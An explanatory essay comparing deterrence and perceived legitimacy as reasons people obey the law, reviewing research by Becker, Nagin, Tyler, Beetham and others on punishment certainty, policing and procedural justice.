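# Legitimacy and Deterrence as Reasons to Obey Law and Rule

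## What it means to comply, and the two reasons compared

Compliance is behaviour that conforms to a rule or order, whatever the motive. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road late at night complies, and so does one who stops because a police car is waiting at the corner. Sociologists, criminologists and economists have long disagreed about what produces compliance across a whole population. Some attribute it to fear of punishment, while others hold that people obey mainly when they think the authority behind the rule is entitled to obedience. The disagreement matters to anyone running a police force, a court or a tax office because the two explanations imply different spending priorities.

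The legal scholar Tracey Meares, as Chicago magazine recounts, asks why drivers stop at red lights late at night, when the streets are clear and they could easily get away with driving on. The case is useful because fear of punishment ought to be weak there. At least four motives could be at work, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching the driver stop. The driver may fear a camera or a hidden patrol. She may think she owes the law obedience even where obeying it does no good. She may stop out of habit, before she has thought about it. Or she may agree with the rule and would stop even if no law required it.

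People can also obey for both reasons at once. The German sociologist Max Weber (1947), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, published after his death, gave the example of a civil servant who arrives at the office at the same time every day. Weber thought the official does this partly from custom and self-interest, but also because disobedience would bring unpleasant consequences and because the official usually finds the idea of neglecting a duty abhorrent.

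Deterrence, the prevention of violations through the threat of punishment, works on the first of the driver's motives. Perceived legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed, works on the second. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, describes it as a feeling of obligation that leads people to set their own interests aside because they think an authority is entitled to decide what they should do. It is easy to confuse with agreement. Someone who keeps to a speed limit because it seems about right may simply agree with it, but someone who thinks it absurdly low and keeps to it out of respect for the body that set it shows perceived legitimacy.

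Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes decisions and treats people, as distinct from the fairness of the outcome. Bottoms and Tankebe identify the same two components in *Beyond Procedural Justice*. For example, a police officer might hear a motorist out and still give him a fine he doesn't deserve. Procedural justice concerns how officials act, whereas perceived legitimacy is a belief held by the public. Whether fair procedures and treatment produce that belief is an empirical question.

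### Belief in an authority and its justification

People can hold this belief about an authority that does not deserve it. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, based his account of authority on what people believe and deliberately left out whether the authority deserves it. He argued that rulers never rely only on their subjects' interests, habits and affections, but also cultivate a belief in their right to rule. That belief can have three grounds. Legal authority rests on the belief that the rules are lawful and that office-holders may issue commands under them. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Weber included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples of charisma, even though he remarked that Smith may have been a very sophisticated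 swindler, because the classification depended only on how followers saw their leader.

Philosophers usually ask whether an authority is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts Weber's descriptive concept with a normative one, under which an authority is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification. On Joseph Raz's version, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A traffic department that times its lights well might meet this standard even for drivers who loathe it, while a revered prophet might not.

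The political theorist David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, took a position between the two. Power is legitimate, for Beetham, to the extent that it meets three conditions, and each has its own way of failing:

| Condition | What failure looks like | Beetham's name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power conforms to established rules | A coup, or an official who exceeds the powers of the office | Illegitimacy |
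| Beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify the rules | Hereditary rule after people stop believing in superior birth | Legitimacy deficit |
| The ruled show their consent in acts such as voting or swearing an oath | Non-cooperation or open disobedience | Delegitimation |

Meeting all three conditions would still not prove an authority morally justified, because Beetham measures the rules against the beliefs of the society in question, not a universal standard. But the conditions can reveal weaknesses that a report of opinion would miss. Beetham's example is the British electoral system, whose results drifted away from the proportion of votes cast while the public's belief in representation did not change. The weakness existed before people acknowledged it, so a poll asking whether they thought the system legitimate might not have detected it.

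Beetham concluded that asking people whether they believe in an authority's legitimacy is the wrong way to study it, and called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". This seems too strong where the aim is to explain why a particular driver or taxpayer obeys. That person acts on a belief, and the state's legal basis matters only so far as it contributes to that belief. Beetham is more convincing when he insists that people have reasons for such beliefs. If legitimacy were merely a government's skill at making people believe in it, we would have to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist regimes in 1989 as a failure of public relations.

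A darker reason to keep belief in legitimacy separate from justification comes from Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton's work on what they call authorization, which Tyler cites. Once people accept an authority's right to decide, they may stop applying their ordinary moral judgement to what it orders. High perceived legitimacy is useful to whoever holds power, but it is not obviously good for everyone else.

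### What authorities want from people

"Obedience" covers several kinds of behaviour. The simplest is compliance on the spot, as when an officer tells a man to move along and he moves. Tyler cites an observational study by Stephen Mastrofski and colleagues that put the rate of non-compliance with the police at around 22 per cent. A second kind is compliance that continues when nobody is watching. People who give way while the police are present often go back to what they were doing once the police leave, and parents who accept a custody order in the courtroom may ignore it at home. Active cooperation goes further, as when people report crimes, come to public meetings or join a neighbourhood watch, mostly without any rule requiring it.

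Deterrence and legitimacy each work best on different parts of this range. The threat of punishment is strongest while an officer is present, and deterrence then needs little help from other motives. After the officer leaves, the threat depends on the chance of detection, which cameras and audits can raise considerably. Threats have little effect on a witness who keeps quiet, because the witness has usually done nothing a court could punish. Tyler therefore bases the case for legitimacy mainly on continued compliance and cooperation, and claims only that it works at least as well as deterrence for plain compliance. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, 2019), which focuses on whether government keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers services, likewise treats paying a compulsory tax separately from volunteering for military service.

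Much argument at cross purposes comes from ignoring these differences. If a survey finds that people who respect the police report more crimes, that is not evidence against deterrence as an explanation of why people refrain from theft. Cooperation also does not always come from respect. Tyler acknowledges that people may help the police because they believe the police are controlling crime effectively, which is a calculation of benefit.

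### Reading motives from behaviour

A little arithmetic shows why observed obedience cannot reveal its motive. Let *b* be what the driver would gain by running the light. Let *e* be the penalty she expects, discounted by the chance that she gets away with it, and let *d* be the weight of her sense of duty. Leaving habit and agreement aside, she stops whenever

*e* + *d* > *b*.

An observer who sees her stop learns that the sum of *e* and *d* is larger than *b*, but not how much each contributes. Removing one motive gives only limited further information. If *e* and *d* are each larger than *b*, she will still stop after the city takes down its cameras, even though the cameras alone would have been enough to stop her. If neither is larger than *b* on its own, removing either one makes her drive on, so whichever one the researcher removes will look like the whole cause.

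Survey researchers ask people how much risk they see in breaking the law, how obliged they feel to obey it, and which laws they break, then check which answers go together. Tyler reports that perceived legitimacy and moral agreement with the law both predicted compliance better than estimated risk did. But people who obey for some other reason may speak well of the authority afterwards, and a strict upbringing might produce both the respect and the obedience.

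Randomized trials deal with that difficulty. A tax office might randomly send some taxpayers a letter that threatens an audit and others a letter that appeals to duty. The groups then differ, on average, only in the letter they received, so a difference in payment is the letter's effect. The trial doesn't show why the letter had that effect. An appeal to duty also reminds people that the tax office knows where to find them, so it may work partly through deterrence.

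Laboratory work can go further and remove motives by design. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) used a computer task close to the case of the driver on the empty road. Online participants moved a circle past a red traffic light to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second, and they were told that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost them about half their money. They acted alone and anonymously, and jumping the light hurt nobody and carried no punishment. Of 4,970 participants, 70 per cent waited. Of another 2,762 who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, 58 per cent waited.

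Fear and concern for others can hardly explain this. Habit might, because everyone has learned to wait at red lights, so Gächter and colleagues ran a version that replaced the light with a grey area and used a vanishing cross as the signal to go. Sixty per cent of 1,251 people still waited, though few could have had a habit of waiting for that signal. That leaves two motives, respect for the rule simply because it is a rule and the wish to do what others do or approve of. In further experiments the researchers added penalties, and consequences for other people. Both raised conformity, but the two remaining motives still accounted for most of it. This is good evidence that many people follow rules without being threatened. It is weaker evidence for perceived legitimacy, because respecting a rule is not the same as believing that whoever made it has a right to obedience, and a rule in an online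 game is very different from a tax demand. Moreover, about 40 per cent of those who understood the payments broke the rule and took the money.

Researchers also try to separate the motives outside the laboratory, using natural experiments in which one motive changes and the others stay roughly the same. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found such an experiment in the parking habits of United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002 diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines, so *e* was close to zero for all of them. Kuwait's diplomats ran up about 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's about 141, while those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. In general, diplomats from countries with more corruption left more tickets unpaid. The city then began to strip the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets,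 and violations fell by about 98 per cent.

So a norm was enough to make some diplomats comply, but most of the offenders complied only when they faced a penalty. Fisman and Miguel judged that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in norms between countries. They also found that violations rose the longer a diplomat stayed in New York, especially among those from low-corruption countries, which suggests that good habits weaken where nobody enforces the rule. The data record only unpaid tickets, however, so part of the fall may reflect diplomats who kept parking illegally but started to pay. Diplomats also brought the norm from home, so it need not have involved any view about New York's right to fine them.

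### The claim about cost and durability

Writers on legitimacy often claim that control based on perceived fairness takes fewer resources and lasts longer than control based on threats. Either hypothesis could be true without the other.

Tyler points out that offenders hide what they do, so an authority that relies on deterrence must pay for surveillance to find them and for prisons to make the threat credible. If most people comply without supervision, it can spend that money on other things. Beetham adds that people under coercion do only what the rules require and feign incompetence, so the powerful get obedience but little useful effort. But fair treatment also takes officers' time, hearings and appeals, and an authority whose threats everyone believes seldom has to carry them out. Beetham also concedes that coercion served slave-owners and early industrial employers well enough, because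 the quality of the work mattered little to them and replacements were plentiful. A fair comparison of costs would have to hold the kind and amount of behaviour constant.

Durability can mean that compliance continues when surveillance lapses, or that it survives a shock such as a lost war or an economic slump. Weber argued, without offering data, that an order people follow from expediency is generally much less stable than one they follow from habit, which in turn is much less stable than one they believe is binding. A few pages earlier in the same book, however, he remarks that regularities based on self-interest, such as prices in a free market, are often far more stable than they would be if people were acting on norms and duties.

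Beetham's main illustration is again Eastern Europe. He argues that a regime without legitimacy has only force to defend it, and the communist governments there collapsed once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would no longer intervene. But those governments had by then lasted some forty years, and it is easy to diagnose a lack of legitimacy after a government has fallen. A proper test of the claim would compare authorities with and without legitimacy under similar strain, including those that survived.

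## The case for deterrence: obeying because of the risk of punishment

The case for deterrence is much older than research on legitimacy. The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that it is better to prevent crimes than to punish them, and that what restrains people is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility". The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made similar arguments. Later researchers took from their work three properties of punishment to measure: its certainty, swiftness and severity, either actual or as people perceive them. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the modern evidence in *Deterrence* (2017) and thinks Beccaria was nearly right.

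The economist Gary Becker gave the theory its modern form in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted in 1974. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker traced his interest to a day when he was late to examine a student at Columbia University. He could pay for a parking lot or park illegally on the street. He weighed the likelihood of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the lot, chose the street, and got no ticket. He then asked the student to work out the best strategy for both the parkers and the police, which he had not yet done himself.

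Becker assumed that criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He granted in his lecture that many people refrain, for moral reasons, from profitable crimes that nobody would detect. But he added that we would not need police or jails if everyone were like that.

### Becker's rule

Let *g* be what a person would gain from an offence, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the cost of the punishment to that person. Someone who is risk neutral, which means that only the average outcome matters to them, complies when

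*g* < *pF*.

This is the earlier calculation for the driver at the red light, but it leaves out her sense of duty and splits the expected penalty into its probability and severity.

If breaking a rule is worth $100 to a risk-neutral person and the fine is $1,000, the risk of punishment must exceed 10 per cent to deter them. At 8 per cent, the expected penalty is only $80, so they break the rule. The authorities can double the risk to 16 per cent or double the fine to $2,000. Either change raises the expected penalty to $160, so both should deter equally well.

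Doubling the risk costs more than doubling a fine, however, because it takes more police and court time, and a fine can be raised with little more than a vote in the legislature. Becker accepted the awkward implication that, if offenders were risk neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost none of them and give those few extremely harsh punishments. He suggested that this kind of saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few offenders and treated them so harshly.

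The conclusion changes if people care about risk itself. A 16 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and an 8 per cent chance of losing $2,000 have the same average loss. People who dislike risk find the second worse because the possible loss is larger, while people who enjoy risk find the first worse. Becker knew that people with experience of the courts generally believed certainty mattered more than severity. He showed that in his model this could be true only if offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. The model therefore allows either certainty or severity to be the stronger deterrent, and finding out which is stronger requires evidence.

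### Longer sentences

The first wave of studies, in the 1960s and 1970s, compared American states' crime rates with how often and how long they imprisoned people. These comparisons could not separate cause from effect, because crime also influences punishment, for example when a surge in crime overloads the courts. They also could not separate deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents crimes by keeping prisoners locked up. Nagin relies instead on five later studies that he considers convincing.

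David Lee and Justin McCrary tested deterrence in Florida, where people who turn 18 pass from the juvenile courts to the much harsher adult courts. They looked in individual arrest histories for a sudden drop in offending at that age. The expected period of detention after an arrest rose by about 230 per cent, yet offending fell by only about 2 per cent, which they could not distinguish from no change. Randi Hjalmarsson found that young men's estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average when they legally became adults, but found no convincing sign that they offended less.

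Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which mandates at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence. They compared people who had two strikes with people who had one strike and had been tried for a second, but were convicted of an offence that did not count as a strike. The two groups were alike in age, race and time already served. Those facing the 25-year sentence had about 20 per cent fewer arrests. This deterrent effect is real but small for such a severe penalty, and Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from a programme that moved gun offenders with felony records into the federal courts, where sentences were much longer.

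The fifth study had the opposite result. David Weisburd and colleagues ran a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. They found that the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells".

Nagin reconciles the five studies by supposing that severity has diminishing returns, so that going from no jail to a few days matters a good deal, but going from ten years to twenty matters little. That reading fits the results, although paying a debt is a different kind of act from refraining from robbery. It also means that these studies, which concern changes to a system that already punishes heavily, don't show that crime would stay the same if punishment disappeared.

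Research on the death penalty is even less informative. In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) point out that seemingly minor changes to the statistical model move the estimated effect from 100 lives lost to 300 lives saved. Their conclusion that the data are uninformative seems better than Tyler's view, in *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), that the failure to find a deterrent effect is a very strong finding.

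### More police

In September 1944 the German forces occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. According to the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenaes, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. Deterrence would produce this pattern, since visible patrols threaten robbers more than fraudsters. However, other sources of disorder under the occupation could also have contributed to the rise in street crime.

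In peacetime, the main difficulty in measuring how police affect crime is that cities hire more police when crime is rising, which can make police look like a cause of crime. Researchers therefore look for changes in policing that were not caused by changes in crime. Steven Levitt used politicians' tendency to enlarge police forces before elections. William Evans and Emily Owens used federal grants for hiring officers. Lan Shi studied Cincinnati, where police made fewer arrests for minor crimes after a white officer's killing of an unarmed Black man was followed by riots and a federal investigation. Jonathan Klick and Tabarrok used the terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., after 2001, during which police presence around the National Mall seems to have increased by about half.

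The table shows the change in crime that would accompany a 10 per cent increase in policing, calculated from their estimates as Durlauf and Nagin report them. Evans and Owens measured policing by expenditure.

| Study | Source of the change in policing | Violent crime | Property crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | Elections | −10% | −3% |
| Evans and Owens | Federal grants | −10% | −3% |
| Shi | Police withdrawal after a riot | −5% | −3% |
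| Klick and Tabarrok | Terrorism alerts | −3% (all crime) | |

These estimates are similar, but they are less certain than that suggests. McCrary corrected a technical error in Levitt's work and found no significant effect. Levitt then used a different method and obtained estimates close to his original ones. The terrorism alerts were brief, so some thieves may have just delayed their thefts until the alerts ended. Extra officers may also reduce crime by locking up offenders as well as by deterring them. Still, the studies have different weaknesses and produce similar estimates, and Durlauf and Nagin conclude that 10 per cent more police reduces total crime by roughly 3 per cent.

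How the police spend their time matters as much as how many there are. Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that 3 per cent of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd then chose some of these hot spots at random and roughly doubled the patrols there. Calls about crime fell by between 6 and 13 per cent compared with the other hot spots. Anthony Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing, seven of which had found significant reductions. Crime did not simply move to neighbouring streets, and in some places it fell there too.

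By contrast, racing to answer emergency calls does little to deter crime, probably because most people call after the offender has left. Nagin therefore distinguishes two jobs that police do. As apprehension agents they catch people who have committed crimes, and as sentinels they stop crimes from happening. Officers parked outside a liquor store are acting as sentinels, and Nagin believes that most of the deterrence from policing comes from this role. Sentinel work produces no arrests, so a city that judges its police by arrests per crime will miss much of what they achieve.

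These results led Nagin to amend Beccaria. Punishment follows a crime only if the police catch the offender, a prosecutor brings charges, a court convicts and a judge imposes a sentence. The certainty of punishment is the product of these probabilities, and almost all the evidence concerns the first. Nagin therefore concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of what follows. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarized Nagin's work for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016). The summary goes further than Nagin, asserting that the certainty of being caught deters people and the fear of being punished does not. That can't be quite right, because an arrest with no unpleasant consequences would deter nobody. Nagin draws this lesson from the trial with unpaid fines.

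### Why certainty matters more than severity

Becker's own explanation was that offenders like risk, but other explanations do not need that assumption. One is that an arrest brings harms beyond the legal penalty. Family and friends disapprove, and an employer may find out. Suppose the fine is still $1,000, and the shame and lost income from an arrest are as bad for the offender as losing another $3,000. Doubling the chance of arrest doubles the offender's expected loss. Doubling the fine raises the total loss from an arrest from $4,000 to $5,000, so the expected loss rises by only a quarter.

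These informal consequences vary between people. After a trial in Minneapolis found that mandatory arrest reduced repeat domestic violence, researchers repeated it in other cities. Arrest deterred repeat violence in two of them but not in three others. Richard Berk and colleagues examined the differences and found that arrest seemed to deter men of higher social status but make men of lower status more violent. Men with more to lose from an arrest may fear it more, which would also explain why stigma might weaken where many people have criminal records.

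Delay also weakens the deterrent effect of long sentences, because most of the time served lies far in the future and people who commit crimes tend to be impulsive. If someone gives each year in prison four-fifths as much weight as the year before, ten years count for about as much as 4.5 years at full weight, and twenty years for about 4.9. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty then raises its deterrent value by only 11 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of serving the original sentence would double that value.

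The same reasoning suggests that punishment should be swift, but the argument is clearer for fines than for prison, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, while many people would rather get a prison term over with. Swiftness is also hard to measure, and researchers have largely neglected it, so there is less support for Tyler's ranking of swiftness between certainty and severity than for ranking certainty above severity.

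Finally, a threat can work only through what people believe. Raymond Paternoster, in *How much do we really know about criminal deterrence?* (2010), explains that for deterrence to work, the actual risk of punishment must shape the perceived risk, and the perceived risk must shape behaviour. NIJ notes that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, so they may not notice when a legislature doubles a sentence, but they are more likely to notice a police officer on the corner.

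Researchers disagree about how people respond to the risks they perceive. Durlauf and Nagin cite experiments in which people exaggerate small probabilities and react most strongly to changes near zero or near certainty. This would help explain the effect of hot-spot policing, which raises a risk that is usually very low. But Paternoster, as Tyler reports, holds that a risk has little or no influence below about 30 per cent. These two accounts can hardly both be true of the same people. Durlauf and Nagin say they know of no research on how people who are about to commit a crime turn real risks into perceived ones.

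### Reducing crime and imprisonment together

If certainty deters more than severity, a government may be able to have less crime and fewer prisoners at once. Durlauf and Nagin's model shows how. Let *C* be the number of crimes in a year, *p* the chance that a crime leads to prison, and *L* the length of the sentence in years. The number of people in prison at any time is then roughly

*C* × *p* × *L*.

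In a city with 1,000 burglaries a year, where one burglary in ten sends somebody to prison for two years, about 200 burglars would be in prison at any time. If the city doubles the risk to one in five and halves the sentence to one year, the expected sentence for a burglary, *pL*, is still 0.2 years. If the higher risk deters some burglars and burglaries fall to 900 a year, the prison population falls to 180.

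With *pL* fixed, the number of prisoners rises and falls with the number of crimes. Both fall as long as a given percentage increase in certainty prevents more crime than the same percentage cut in sentences encourages. If offenders disliked risk, which Becker's model allows, and nothing else favoured certainty, the recommendation would be reversed, because rare arrests and long sentences would be cheaper and deter better.

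The argument depends on cutting prison sentences. If the city doubled the risk and left sentences at two years, 900 burglaries would put 360 people in prison. With sentences unchanged, imprisonment falls only if crime drops by more than 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the certainty of punishment. Durlauf and Nagin knew of no policing strategy that had been shown to achieve this, partly because evaluations counted crimes but not arrests.

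Shorter sentences also free some people who will offend again, but probably not many of those who have already served a long term, since they are older by then. Nagin cites a government study in which released prisoners aged 40 or over were rearrested for violent crime at a rate 56 per cent lower than those aged 24 or under. Prison also does not seem to make people less likely to reoffend, which gives little reason to expect that a longer stay would. Petrich, Pratt and colleagues (2021), in *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, combined 116 studies and found that custody, compared with penalties such as probation, either makes no difference to reoffending or slightly increases it.

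In a later review, *Imprisonment and Crime* (2011), Durlauf and Nagin again favoured certainty over severity but found little guidance in the statistical literature on how to use the police to reduce both imprisonment and crime. In the United States, money saved on prisons also does not automatically go to policing, because local governments run most police forces while states and the federal government run the prisons.

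### Why surveys make deterrence look weaker

The surveys alone give weaker support for deterrence. Paternoster judged the connection between perceived risk and offending "modest to negligible", a phrase also associated with *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory* (2006), a meta-analysis by Travis Pratt and others. Tyler cites Robert MacCoun's work on drug laws, in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variance in drug use.

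That number measures how far beliefs about risk account for the differences between people who use drugs and people who don't, which is not what the police studies measure. Friends, tastes and opportunities may account for much more of those differences, and the threat of arrest may still reduce drug use across the whole population. For example, almost everyone believes they would be caught if they robbed a police station, and almost nobody tries it. In a survey, perceived risk would explain none of the variance in that crime, because everyone perceives the same risk.

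It is also hard to tell from surveys whether believing the risk of punishment is low leads people to offend or results from offending. People who break the law and get away with it learn that the risk is low. This would make deterrence look stronger than it is, though careless or vague answers would have the opposite effect.

A harder problem for deterrence is the first link in Paternoster's chain, between the actual and perceived risks of punishment. *Arrested Development*, a critical paper on deterrence theory and policy, reports that several studies have compared the two and none has found a relationship. Policy cannot deter people if it cannot change what they believe about the risk. Yet extra patrols do reduce crime. The most likely explanation is that a thief can see a patrol car and walk on without knowing the county's arrest rate. Surveys that ask about risk in general would miss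 a judgement that he makes on one street and soon forgets.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same result. Durlauf and Nagin call a 3 per cent fall in crime from 10 per cent more police "substantial", but another reader might reasonably call it modest. *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009), which examined 700 studies, found that researchers' methods also influenced their results. The deterrent effects were clearest for minor crimes, administrative offences and breaches of informal norms, and less clear for serious crimes such as murder.

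Tyler, who has spent much of his career arguing for legitimacy, now accepts in a review for a project on strategic deterrence that deterrence "can and often does 'work'", and that it works better against burglary and other crimes people commit for money than against crimes of sudden anger. He also recommends concentrating police on the places and people with the highest risk, much as Nagin does. He objects that the effects are small for the resources they require, and that leaders expect too much of them. When threats have less effect than expected, he argues, governments tend to make penalties harsher, because that takes fewer resources than surveillance. They then rely on severity, the weakest part of deterrence, after losing some of the public trust that might have made people willing to cooperate.

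## The case for legitimacy: Tyler's research on fair treatment and obedience

Tyler thinks legitimacy gives authorities an alternative to deterrence, and that it depends mainly on how officials treat the public. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, recommend building perceived legitimacy to supplement threats, because it predicts obedience to the law and cooperation with the police at least as well as perceived risk does.

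### From fair treatment to obedience

Tyler's model is a chain of causes. Suppose an officer pulls a driver over for speeding. In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), Tyler lists four things that usually determine whether she will think he acted fairly. The first is voice, the chance to give her side of the story before he makes up his mind. The second is neutrality, which means that he goes by the facts and applies the same rules to her as to anyone else. The third is respect, meaning both ordinary courtesy and respect for her legal rights. The fourth is trustworthy motives, which means she believes that he is honest with her and has considered her needs.

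If a driver stopped for speeding decides that the procedure was fair, she becomes more inclined to think that the police are entitled to obedience. Because of that belief, she accepts the ticket, and the following week she keeps to the limit on a road with no patrols. When somebody breaks into her neighbour's house, she calls the police and tells them what she saw.

Tyler (1997) argues in *Procedural Fairness and Compliance with the Law* that authorities cannot enforce the law by threats alone, so they need most people to comply willingly most of the time. Willing compliance depends on whether people think the authorities are legitimate and the law is morally right. Perceived legitimacy depends on whether people think the authorities make decisions fairly, and an important part of that judgement is how officials treat them. This can apply even to people who never meet a police officer, because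 they have opinions about what the police generally do in their neighbourhood.

Each link in the chain is a separate claim that could be false even if the others are true. Fairness may also sometimes win people over directly, without changing what they think of the law. Tyler and two colleagues analysed surveys about taxes, social security and law enforcement, and found that fair procedure was more closely connected with acceptance among people who doubted the law's legitimacy.

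Tyler's 1988 article *What Is Procedural Justice?* found that what people meant by a fair procedure depended on the situation, not on the kind of person involved. Having a say, for instance, matters most when an authority is settling a dispute among several people. Rich and poor, or left and right, often disagree about which outcome would be fair. But if they agree on what makes a hearing fair, an authority might win acceptance from all of them without first settling the moral argument.

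### Why people who lose should care about procedure

Courts and police often disappoint people, and they would alienate someone with every judgment if acceptance depended on getting a good result. Tyler's favourite example of people resenting a good result comes from a Chicago traffic court, where judges commonly dismissed minor cases if the driver turned up, on the theory that coming to court was punishment enough. The drivers left with no fine and no record, but when Tyler interviewed them, they were consistently angry that nobody had listened to the evidence they had come to present.

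Tyler and Jonathan Casper found something similar among defendants facing felony charges, who had much more to lose. Whether the experience changed these defendants' opinion of the law in general depended mainly on how fairly they thought the system had handled their case.

There are several explanations for this. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker proposed that people want control. As Tyler describes their theory, litigants judge a procedure by how much influence it gives them over the decision. They value being heard because it can get them a better result, and someone who lost after a full hearing at least had a chance of winning. But this does not explain the Chicago drivers' anger very well, because they had already won.

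Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind suggested that people care about fair treatment because it shows their standing in a group. An official who listens and is polite shows a person that she counts as a full member of the community, while one who dismisses her shows the opposite. Losing her case need not insult her, but if an official does, a favourable verdict cannot make up for it.

Lind later offered a less flattering explanation, which the public policy scholar David Thacher (2019) discusses alongside Tyler's in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*. In this account, people do care about fair outcomes but often cannot tell whether they have received one, so they use fair treatment as a clue. For example, a driver seldom knows whether the officer had a good reason to stop her, but if he is respectful, she gives him the benefit of the doubt.

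Some of Tyler's own data fit Lind's account rather well. Tyler and David Rottman surveyed Californians about their confidence in the state's courts. Among the public, the quality of treatment mattered about twice as much as the fairness of outcomes. Among attorneys, who are much better placed to tell a good decision from a bad one, the fairness of decisions mattered more than treatment. Attorneys differ from the public in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But if Lind is right, people who trust officials because of their good manners may stop trusting them once they learn what the officials have been doing.

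### The Chicago study

Tyler became known for a study reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 1990). In the spring of 1984, interviewers spoke by telephone with a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents for about 25 minutes each. They asked what people thought of the police and the courts, how often they broke everyday laws, and what dealings they had had with either institution in the past year. A year later, the interviewers spoke again with a random 804 of them, which let Tyler check whether people whose attitudes had changed also behaved differently.

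Tyler compared three possible reasons for compliance: the perceived risk of punishment, perceived legitimacy, and moral agreement with the law. Each had some influence of its own, with moral agreement the strongest, legitimacy second and risk last. According to the publisher's summary of the 2006 edition, people obey because they believe the law is legitimate, "not because they fear punishment". This overstates the result, because fear of punishment did have an effect and legitimacy was not the strongest influence.

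Tyler still had practical reasons to concentrate on legitimacy. Officials can do more to change what people think of the police than to change their moral convictions. Moral convictions also give people a reason to obey only the laws they agree with, while perceived legitimacy should encourage them to obey the rest.

*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991) is a review of the book by Lee Hamilton, Kelman's co-author on authorization. Hamilton admired the data, which were far richer than the experiments on undergraduates that much of the field relied on, but warned lawyers that Tyler's causal models were "theories, not facts", because other arrangements of causes could fit the same answers. The second wave was the study's great strength but also its smallest part. To study the effect of real encounters, Tyler could use only people with a personal stake in one, which left 652 in the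 first wave and 291 in the second. Hamilton thought these results most needed replication.

The measure of legitimacy has another problem. Tyler reports that almost all Americans accept a duty to obey even laws they think are mistaken. A belief that nearly everyone holds cannot explain why some people break the law and others don't, just as perceived risk cannot explain who robs police stations when nearly everyone thinks the risk is high. Legitimacy may therefore do more to keep order than such surveys can show. It is equally possible that people say they accept the duty because that is the respectable answer, but don't let it guide what they do.

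### New York and California

Tyler and Jason Sunshine repeated the comparison with 1,653 residents of New York City, and Tyler and his colleagues applied it to employees in other studies. The table shows the results as Tyler reports them. The middle columns contain standardized coefficients, which are expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. A coefficient of 0.13 means that if two people differ by one standard deviation in perceived legitimacy but are alike on the other factors in the analysis, their compliance will differ by 0.13 standard deviations on average. The last column shows how much of the variation in behaviour all the factors explain together.

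| People surveyed | Behaviour | Perceived legitimacy | Perceived risk | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York residents | Obeying the law | 0.13 | 0.08 | 3% |
| New York residents | Helping the police | 0.29 | 0.11 | 11% |
| 540 corporate bankers | Following workplace rules | 0.28 | 0.02* | 8% |
| 209 police officers and federal agents | Following workplace rules | 0.28 | 0.05* | 12% |

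*In the workplace studies this factor combines the risks of breaking rules with the gains from following them.

In New York, legitimacy predicted compliance only slightly better than perceived risk did. The gap was much larger for cooperation, where Tyler expects threats to be least useful. Perceived risk still predicted cooperation, which is a little strange because people aren't punished for missing a neighbourhood meeting. Perhaps people who think the police catch most offenders also think helping the police is worthwhile.

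The figures in the last column are a reason to avoid large claims. In New York, legitimacy, risk and police performance together explained only 3 per cent of the variation in compliance, less than the 5 per cent in MacCoun's drug research that Tyler cites as evidence against deterrence. Explaining a small share of the variation doesn't prove that a factor has a small effect, but if Tyler makes that argument for legitimacy, he must also accept it for deterrence.

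The New York data also allow a rough calculation for the whole chain. The coefficient from procedural justice to perceived legitimacy was 0.35, compared with 0.20 for the fairness with which the police distribute their services and almost nothing for police performance. If both links are causal, a rise of one standard deviation in procedural justice should raise compliance, by way of legitimacy, by

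0.35 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05

standard deviations. For cooperation the result is 0.35 × 0.29, or about 0.10. Fairness may also work by other routes, but these are small effects for a change in public opinion that few police forces could bring about quickly.

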